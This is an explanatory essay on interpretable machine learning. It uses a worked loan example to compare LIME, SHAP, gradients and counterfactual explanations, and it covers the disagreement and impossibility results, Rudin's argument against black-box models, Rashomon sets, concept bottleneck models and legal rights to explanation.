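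Suppose a second model also uses data on whether people intend to have a child. It gives 200 of the same people an 80% chance and the other 800 a 5% chance. If 160 people in the smaller group and 40 in the larger one have a child, this model is well calibrated too. Someone with a 20% chance according to the first model may have an 80% chance according to the second, and neither number is a mistake. Each is how often people have a child among those to whom that model gives the same chance.

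Both models forecast the same total, but the second separates people better, with an average Brier score of 0.07 against 0.16 for the first. Calibration alone therefore can't show that a model predicts individuals well. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

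Even when a model separates people well, many individual outcomes can remain uncertain. In the New York bail study, 44% of the released defendants whom the model rated riskiest appeared in court. The model had correctly identified a high-risk group, but its inputs could not determine which members would appear.

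## Explaining one decision after it is made

When a bank uses a model to estimate loan applicants' risk of default, an applicant it refuses may want to know why their estimate was so high. This question is about the model, so it has an answer even if the estimate poorly predicts whether that person would have repaid. Post-hoc explanation methods try to answer it for a model that has already been trained.

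Suppose the model uses two yes-or-no factors. Factor A is a missed payment in the past year and factor B is a recent change of job. The estimated risk is 0.10 for people with neither factor, 0.20 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.50 with both. The bank refuses anyone with a risk of 0.30 or more, so it refuses an applicant who has both. (The figures are invented.)

This model is transparent, since anyone can read all four of its outputs, but there is still no single answer to how much each factor contributed. Removing A from the refused applicant lowers the risk by 0.40, and removing B lowers it by 0.30. These reductions add up to 0.70, but the applicant's risk is only 0.40 higher than that of someone with neither factor. For someone with neither, adding A alone raises the risk by 0.10, and adding B alone changes nothing.

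The cause is an interaction between the two factors. The risk is 0.10, plus 0.10 if A is present, plus another 0.30 if both factors are present. Because that 0.30 requires both factors, removing either one from a case that has both takes away all of it, and adding just one to a case that has neither adds none of it.

### A local linear stand-in

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), introduced by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, approximates the model near one case with a simple weighted sum. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits the sum to the outputs, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights of the fitted sum are the explanation. For photographs, LIME alters whole segments of the picture, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues describe in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer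 Vision* (2025).

In the loan example, there are only four possible copies. Suppose the unaltered copy has an importance of 1, each copy with one factor removed has ½, and the copy with neither factor has ¼. The best-fitting sum starts at −0.03 and adds 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, which gives the refused applicant a risk of 0.47, close to the model's 0.50. It gives someone with neither factor an impossible risk of −0.03, but the sum is only meant to be accurate near the applicant.

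The answer depends on how much more the closer copies count. If all four copies count equally, A gets a weight of 0.25 and B gets 0.15. If the closest copies dominate, the weights approach 0.40 and 0.30, which are the effects of removing each factor alone. The bank's model doesn't determine which setting to use.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each is added. Take two factors, A and B. If A is added first, it raises the output by 0.10, and B then raises it by 0.30. If B is added first, it changes nothing, and A then raises the output by 0.40. The averages, called Shapley values, are 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B, which add up to the full difference of 0.40.

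The general formula for factor *j* among *p* factors is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other factors. |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those factors are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. With two factors, this share is always ½. Twenty factors form more than a million sets, so software usually uses a sample of them.

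SHAP is an example of feature attribution, which divides one output among the input variables as credit or blame. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) recalls Lloyd Shapley's proof that only his rule has all of four properties:

- The amounts add up to the total.
- Factors that always have the same effect get the same amount.
- A factor that never changes the output gets nothing.
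- If two models' outputs are added together, so are each factor's amounts.

These are sensible rules for dividing up a total, but the applicant may not need that. Someone who learns that B accounts for 0.15 might conclude that their risk without the job change would be 0.35, still too high for a loan. It would actually be 0.20, and the bank would approve the loan.

### The choice of baseline

A model can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in the absent factors with values from a set of cases called the baseline. So far the baseline has been a person with neither factor, but the bank could choose other cases.

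| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither factor | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Someone with A only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Someone with B only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All four types of applicant, equally common | 0.225 | 0.1625 | 0.1125 |

The last row is closest to the usual practice of replacing absent values with those of random cases from the data, as the online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes.

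Every row is correct, yet the missed payment gets all the credit in one and none in another. A lender could therefore pick whichever baseline gives the explanation it prefers, without having to lie. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports the argument that a company has little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, because applicants could then make the smallest change that gets them approved.

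Correlated inputs create another choice, which is how to fill in absent values. Suppose the model also receives a factor C, which always occurs together with A but has no effect on the model's output. SHAP can draw the absent values only from people who match the applicant on the factors that are present. C then gets as much credit as A, because anyone who has C also has A. If SHAP draws the values from everybody instead, C correctly gets no credit, but the model has to score nonexistent people who have C without A. Most software draws from everybody, and SHAP's creators recommend this because it shows which factors affect the model's output.

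### Gradients and heat maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input changes very slightly. Training calculates it for the weights, and the same method works for the inputs. In the loan example, let A and B range from 0 to 1, and let the risk be 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.30AB. For the refused applicant, where both are 1, the gradient is 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. Where both are 0, it is 0.10 for A and 0 for B.

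These match the effects of removing and adding each factor only because the risk changes along a straight line. If the risk in another model jumped at three missed payments and then stayed level, the gradient for a person with five missed payments would be zero, even though having none would greatly reduce the risk.

The Integrated Gradients method deals with such jumps by averaging the gradient for each input along a straight path from a baseline to the case, then multiplying that average by the input's change from the baseline. For the applicant, with a baseline where neither factor is present, this gives 0.25 and 0.15, the same values as SHAP.

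Colouring each pixel of a photograph by the size of its gradient produces a heat map. These maps tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their maps. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that scans the picture for patterns, which produces a grid for each pattern showing where it occurs. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values, giving a map that is blurrier than one made from pixel gradients. RISE doesn't need access to the network's weights. It covers random parts of the picture hundreds or thousands of times and finds which parts were visible when the output was high.

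Researchers often check a heat map by measuring how much it overlaps with the area an expert would mark. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which Grad-CAM increased this overlap by about 30–35%. But overlap shows whether a map looks right to people, not whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. A network that recognises sex from a retina, for example, must be using cues that no doctor would mark. A better check is to delete the pixels the map ranks highest and see how quickly the output falls, although the gaps can confuse the network, as with masked scans.

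In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and found that some kinds of map barely changed. Such a map can't show what a network has learned, even if it neatly outlines the object in the picture. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists this work among many criticisms of importance scores and notes that the scores are more faithful for some tasks and models than for others.

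### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. The refused applicant has two such explanations, because the risk would have been 0.10 without the missed payment and 0.20 without the job change, and either figure would have reversed the refusal.

The answer depends on the bank's limit. If the bank refused anyone with a risk of 0.15 or more, removing the job change would no longer be enough for approval, while the Shapley values would stay the same. The answer also depends on how the designer measures the size of a change, since there is no natural way to compare $1,000 more income with an extra year in a job. The applicant may care more about which changes are possible, since they can't undo a missed payment but can wait until their job is no longer new.

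The methods answer different questions about the same applicant, and all of these answers are right:

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower would the risk be without this factor? | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How much would this factor add for someone with neither? | 0.10 | 0 |
| What is its share of the extra 0.40, averaged over both orders? | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Would the bank approve the loan without it? | Yes | Yes |

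If the factors did not interact, the first three rows would be identical.

### Methods that disagree

In practice, people rarely know exactly what an explanation method has measured. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and another that it had made refusal less likely.

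The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on several models and four datasets. The methods disagreed more on data about loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, than on data about criminal defendants, which had seven. They disagreed even more on a network that sorted news sentences by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, was 0.001.

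Given the loan example, some of this disagreement is expected. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity around the case, while the other two also take into account how far each input is from a baseline. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) concludes that attribution methods can't all be measuring the same kind of importance. "The most important factor" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies the kind of importance, and the disagreement doesn't prove that any one method has failed.

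Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when a model may have found a pattern nobody expected, because the correct explanation will then look wrong.

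*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may help if it makes the model simpler around each case, but agreement alone doesn't show that the shared explanation is faithful to the model.

One method can also give different answers for two models that predict equally well. Suppose income and rent are so closely correlated that one model relies mostly on income and another, equally accurate, mostly on rent. If ties aren't allowed, a ranking that is faithful to each model must put income first for one and rent first for the other, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this. Averaging the scores over many models would give a more stable answer. That makes sense for a researcher studying what matters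 in the data, but a refused applicant needs to know about the model the bank used.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Applicants often want to know what would happen if they changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't be relied on to answer this.

Suppose two banks refuse a loan to an applicant who owes $10,000, each using a model whose only input is the amount owed. Both models give a risk of 0.30 for this applicant and 0.10 for someone with no debt, who serves as the baseline. Because debt is the only input, both attributions assign it the full difference of 0.20. In the first bank's model, the risk rises steadily with debt, so repaying $1,000 would lower it to 0.28. In the second bank's model, the risk peaks at 0.40 for a debt of $5,000 and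 then falls, so repaying $1,000 would raise it to 0.32. The repayment would get the applicant a loan from the first bank but another refusal from the second, even though the attributions are identical.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under these assumptions:

- The amounts add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input also gets what its own function would give it alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
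- The input in question varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.
- The user judges from the attribution alone.

A model's output might rise or fall with debt near the case, and every possible attribution could come from a model of either kind. The same is true of any other two ways the model might behave there. So if a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 20% of the time. Somebody who ignored the attribution and guessed "rising" 80% of the time would do just as well.

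This describes the worst case, and attributions may still be useful for the models that training usually produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, then used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They checked the guesses by changing the input and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test was hard because it involved single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

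The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't directly cover the original loan example, since yes-or-no factors have no values in between. It doesn't rule out the simplest method either, which is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to determine with over 90% reliability whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. A bank can easily test a few factors this way, but the applicant would need access to the model.

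*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that includes counterfactual explanations. It starts with all the models that the bank might be using and that would give this applicant the same output. An explanation is informative if the models that would also give the same explanation are, as a group, less able to fit arbitrary data than the full set. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. They become informative if the bank also guarantees that its model is simple or, for gradients, that the explanation holds for similar applicants too.

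Günther and colleagues call today's explanations meaningless without such guarantees, and doubt that these explanations could satisfy the European Union's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong for counterfactuals. The applicant learns something useful if the bank truthfully says they would have got the loan without the job change, even though this reveals little about how the model treats anyone else. But they can rely on it when they reapply only if nothing else about them has changed.

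### Replies from defenders

Defenders of attribution mostly accept these results and dispute how much they matter. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that a method can be worth using even if it sometimes misleads. In a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. The post also reports that different methods usually gave a coherent picture in its author's work, but this is weak evidence against the systematic comparison by Krishna and colleagues.

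*InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP exactly recovers any model that adds up separate functions of its inputs. The two debt models fit this description because they have only one input. The proof is consistent with that example because it uses the SHAP values for every possible amount of debt. Plotted together, these values would trace out the whole curve and show where it falls, but an applicant gets the value for only one amount. SHAP is therefore more useful to a bank examining its model across thousands of applicants than to any one applicant.

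Plotting SHAP values works less well when inputs interact, because the value for one input then depends on the other inputs too. Interactions are one of the main reasons for using a complex model.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends a different use. Scientists often want to learn about the world rather than the model, and a rough explanation can suggest something to test. Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Attribution maps drew attention to how close fat cells were to the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured these distances, which were shorter in people with diabetes after accounting for age, sex and body-mass index. Because the finding rests on the measurements, a map that misrepresented the model would only have wasted time. Oh relies on this one case and admits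 that he has no measurable standard for when an explanation is good enough. A refused applicant, unlike these researchers, has no independent way to check an explanation.

Many published studies report an attribution and go no further. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models for which SHAP scores are misleading and argues that the main conclusions of many publications based on SHAP need reassessing. The examples don't show how often SHAP misleads in practice, but reassessment is reasonable where a SHAP ranking is the only evidence for a conclusion.

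### Language models

Attribution is harder for language models. A prompt can contain thousands of words, and deleting some of them may leave ungrammatical text that the model would not normally receive, so there is no obvious baseline. The output is also a long series of words, each of which depends on the ones before it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three things to which an output can be attributed: parts of the prompt, concepts represented inside the model, and examples in its training data. To attribute an output to parts of the prompt, researchers usually use gradients or deletions. For training data, they use influence functions, which estimate how the output would have differed if training had given an example more or less weight. The paper argues that all of these methods can succeed but none is guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards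 only good predictions and does nothing to make the model work through steps that an explanation could identify. As its title suggests, the paper favours building interpretability into the model from the start. It adds that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary if an equally good model would have had a different one.

### Tests with people

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how often researchers check whether explanations help people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

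This figure is probably too low. The search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for such tests, and the team did not read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated its method with users. Human tests are uncommon, though perhaps not as rare as the paper's title suggests.

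Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether they found something explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one. Suh and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

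A more useful test is whether people do something better with the explanation than without it. The results depend on the task. Cheng and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM maps helped people identify which object a network was recognising. But Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists did not understand common explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. In an earlier experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a model designed to be easy to interpret can make people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

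## Whether an accurate but unexplained model should decide

Some researchers want people to stop using models that have to be explained after they are built, because such explanations are often unreliable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. Others reply that thorough testing can justify relying on a model nobody understands, and that people can't fully explain their own decisions either.

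### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that people can follow it. For loan or arrest records, such a model is usually a short list of rules or a points score with few variables.

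Her central argument is that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the people it describes can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

Even a formula that accurately imitates a model may use different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores of COMPAS, the commercial tool for assessing defendants. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so such a formula could imitate COMPAS closely even if COMPAS did not use race.

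This argument has less force against counterfactual explanations, which don't try to imitate the whole model and can be correct about a single applicant.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per form, and if staff randomly mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this can't adjust for it sensibly.

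Her alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of errors plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it keeps a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

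COMPAS is a weak test of Rudin's general claim, though. Experts designed it without machine learning, and she thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts don't need to accept a secret formula, but it doesn't show that a short list of rules can replace a complex learned model.

### Why a simple model can be accurate enough

Better evidence comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several methods on the same data:

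| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The last model is readable, and most of the differences are too small to matter. A single decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups also reached about 72%.

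The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into ten equally large groups by how much they owe. In groups 1 to 3, 20% would default, and in groups 8 to 10, 80% would. The share is 49% in groups 4 and 6, and 51% in groups 5 and 7. The most accurate rule is to refuse every group in which more than half would default, namely groups 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It classifies 68.4% of applicants correctly. A simpler rule is to refuse everyone from group 7 upwards, which changes the decision only for group 5. It classifies 68.2% correctly.

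The simple rule does so well because close to half the applicants in each middle group default, so a wrong decision about a whole group lowers accuracy only slightly. If instead everyone in groups 5 and 7 defaulted and nobody in groups 4 and 6 did, the most accurate rule would be correct for 88% of applicants, while no single cut-off could be correct for more than 78%.

The example also shows why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. If the bank used the most accurate rule, a cut-off at group 7 would describe its decisions wrongly for one applicant in ten, but replacing the rule with that cut-off would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Rudin and colleagues make the general point that a complex model's outputs contain no noise, so a simple imitation has to reproduce every detail of them.

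*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that a large Rashomon set guarantees that simpler accurate models exist under certain assumptions, mainly that every complex model has a simpler one close to it. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason to expect large sets when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes overfitting more likely, so analysts who test on new cases find they need simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these are nearly as accurate as the best.

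In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin said she turned to proofs because people did not believe the experiments. She said a larger set of good models can contain more interesting ones, just as a larger sea can hold more interesting fish. In her early work on New York's power grid, she said, a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and the simple models became more accurate than any of the black boxes had been.

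Some noisy problems may still lack a readable model. More training data reduces the risk of overfitting, so analysts have less need to simplify. An outcome may also depend on many weak cues. In the earlier calculation, adding up 400 weak cues gave an AUC of 0.92, but any five of them gave only 0.56. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's best linear model of heart-attack risk had too many variables for a doctor to follow at once, though a much shorter one might have done nearly as well.

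### Equally good models that disagree

A large Rashomon set has a drawback for the people whose cases the models decide. In the loan example, every cut-off from group 4 to group 8 is right about at least 68% of applicants, and the bank has almost no reason based on accuracy to prefer one over another. But a person in group 5 is refused if the bank picks group 4 or 5 as the cut-off, and approved if it picks 6, 7 or 8.

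*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), by Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun, measured how often similarly accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person. It used data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and compared a baseline model with others whose accuracy was within 1% of the baseline's. One competing model reversed the baseline's prediction for 17% of people. For 44%, at least one competing model disagreed with the baseline. In the data on violent offences, 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants had conflicting predictions.

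These are worst-case figures because they count a conflict if any good model disagrees. In the loan example, 40% of applicants could get either decision, depending on the cut-off. But if two banks each picked one of the five cut-offs at random, they would disagree about only 16% of applicants on average. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends measuring this kind of average agreement and concludes that conflicts may be far less severe than the worst case suggests.

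Readable models don't remove the problem, since anyone can understand all five cut-offs. They may make it slightly worse where a more complex model would be more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, in medical data, larger models conflicted less when the extra size made them more accurate. Letting several models vote, and giving no answer when they disagreed, also reduced conflicts, but a group of models is harder to read than one.

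The reasons given for a decision can be as arbitrary as the decision itself. On the FICO data, shuffling an outside credit rating among applicants increased the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. Two lenders using these models could therefore truthfully give different reasons to applicants with identical records.

A person who makes the final decision might ignore an arbitrary score or follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there was little evidence on which happens in practice.

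### Images and text

Rudin's argument from noise doesn't cover every important problem. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. She calls these problems non-noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. They resemble the version of the loan example in which a single cut-off loses ten percentage points.

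Images also lack readable inputs, since a short list of pixels means nothing to a person. Replacing the pixels with quantities that people can name may reduce accuracy, as it seems to have done with retinal photographs.

Concept bottleneck models are meant to make decisions about images readable. A model that identifies birds, for example, first estimates whether a picture shows concepts such as yellow legs or blue wings, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Designers usually choose the concepts in advance, but the list may omit what matters or include things no picture can show, such as "warm to the touch", which appeared in one automatically generated list for skin lesions.

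In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead took the concepts from a trained network. They used a second network to split its activity into parts, most of which are inactive for any given picture. A language model, GPT-4.1, named each part from pictures that strongly activated it, then labelled about 1,000 pictures by whether they showed that concept. The researchers then trained a new layer to recognise the concepts, and a weighted sum to make the final prediction from them.

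| Pictures | Original network | New concept model | Best earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 everyday categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

These figures are for models in which, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of a prediction. The new method narrows the gap, but De Santis told MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, that black boxes still do better. For 1,000 skin lesions, the new method would give about 66 more wrong labels than a black box.

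In return, people can inspect part of the decision. The concept model mistook one lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the prediction became correct. A dermatologist could find and dispute such a mistake without knowing anything about neural networks.

But the concept names can mislead. Each estimate is a graded number whose exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept. With enough concepts, a final layer can use these values to recover most of what the original network computed. Because of this effect, called leakage, models with random words as concepts can match the accuracy of the original network. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage, but De Santis and colleagues found that random words still did much better than chance.

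It also remains unclear how a model gets from a picture to a concept. It might detect "blue-gray nests" by relying on some other feature that usually appears with them. Naming the concepts depends on cues that are visible in example pictures, so it is unreliable for the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

### Relying on tests alone

If the readable model makes more mistakes, a patient may reasonably prefer the opaque one. The philosopher Alex John London defended this choice in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still give lithium to people with bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. The evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible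 mechanism is no substitute for such evidence. He would allow opaque models only for specific tasks in which tests have shown them to be accurate and reliable.

The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to treatments and measures whether they get better, but a high AUC doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use the model. A model can also score well because of a shortcut. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the lungs.

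Conditions can also change after a model is tested. During California's 2018 wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a secret model made by BreezoMeter. Rudin reports that the model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Tests show only how a model performs in conditions like those tested. Someone who understands how the model works has a better chance of foreseeing such failures.

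London's argument is most convincing when a model is clearly more accurate and people soon discover its errors, as when a biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancerous. It is much less convincing for bail. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, and the defendant, unlike a patient, has not agreed to the procedure.

### Whether people face a lower standard

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that critics demand more transparency from machines than from people. Nobody asks judges to describe their brain activity, and people are often unaware of what influenced their decisions. They think a machine's decision needs only the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of reasons, like the observer's account of the bishop move in Dennett's example.

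This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of every weight. But we should still be able to give an everyday reason for a machine's output, and for some machines we can't. For example, nobody can give such a reason why the retinal network classified a particular eye as a woman's.

There are also reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. A harsh judge affects only the defendants in one courtroom, and judges' errors partly cancel out across a city. If every court uses the same model, its mistakes recur in all of them. A defendant who appeals may get a judge who sees the case differently, but running the same model again on the same data gives the same score. Rudin adds that companies profit from selling these models but are not necessarily responsible for individual errors.

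A defendant contesting a decision can bring up something the judge overlooked, and the judge can take it into account, but a model can't use information it has no input for. A defendant who doesn't know which inputs the model used also can't check them for errors. Models are easier to audit than people, though, if the owner gives investigators access, because investigators can run a model thousands of times with one input changed.

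Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain important decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. Under either version, a skin-lesion network could stay in use if it was clearly more accurate than a readable model, but a secret tool that does no better than three rules would be hard to defend.

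### What the law requires

European and American law give people rights to an explanation, but these rights do not amount to Rudin's rule. In the main EU case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

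The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) set out what this means in *Automated credit assessment* (case C-203/22). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

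On a natural reading of "actually", an imitation that reaches the same outputs from different cues would not meet the requirement. Rudin criticizes such explanations for this same mismatch. But the Court did not require companies to use a readable model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right centres on automated decisions. Article 86 requires an account of the decision as a whole and doesn't mention the model's internal workings.

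Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the systems work. It does not require a record of why a network's weights produced a particular output.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay covers Article 12. It is less clear whether it also covers Article 86, which depends on the same definition of high-risk systems but is in a different chapter.

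In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but it can name a factor, such as length of employment, without explaining how that factor counted against them. Such a reason is closer to feature attribution than to a counterfactual, and it has the same problem of depending on the baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders pick out the main factors by comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

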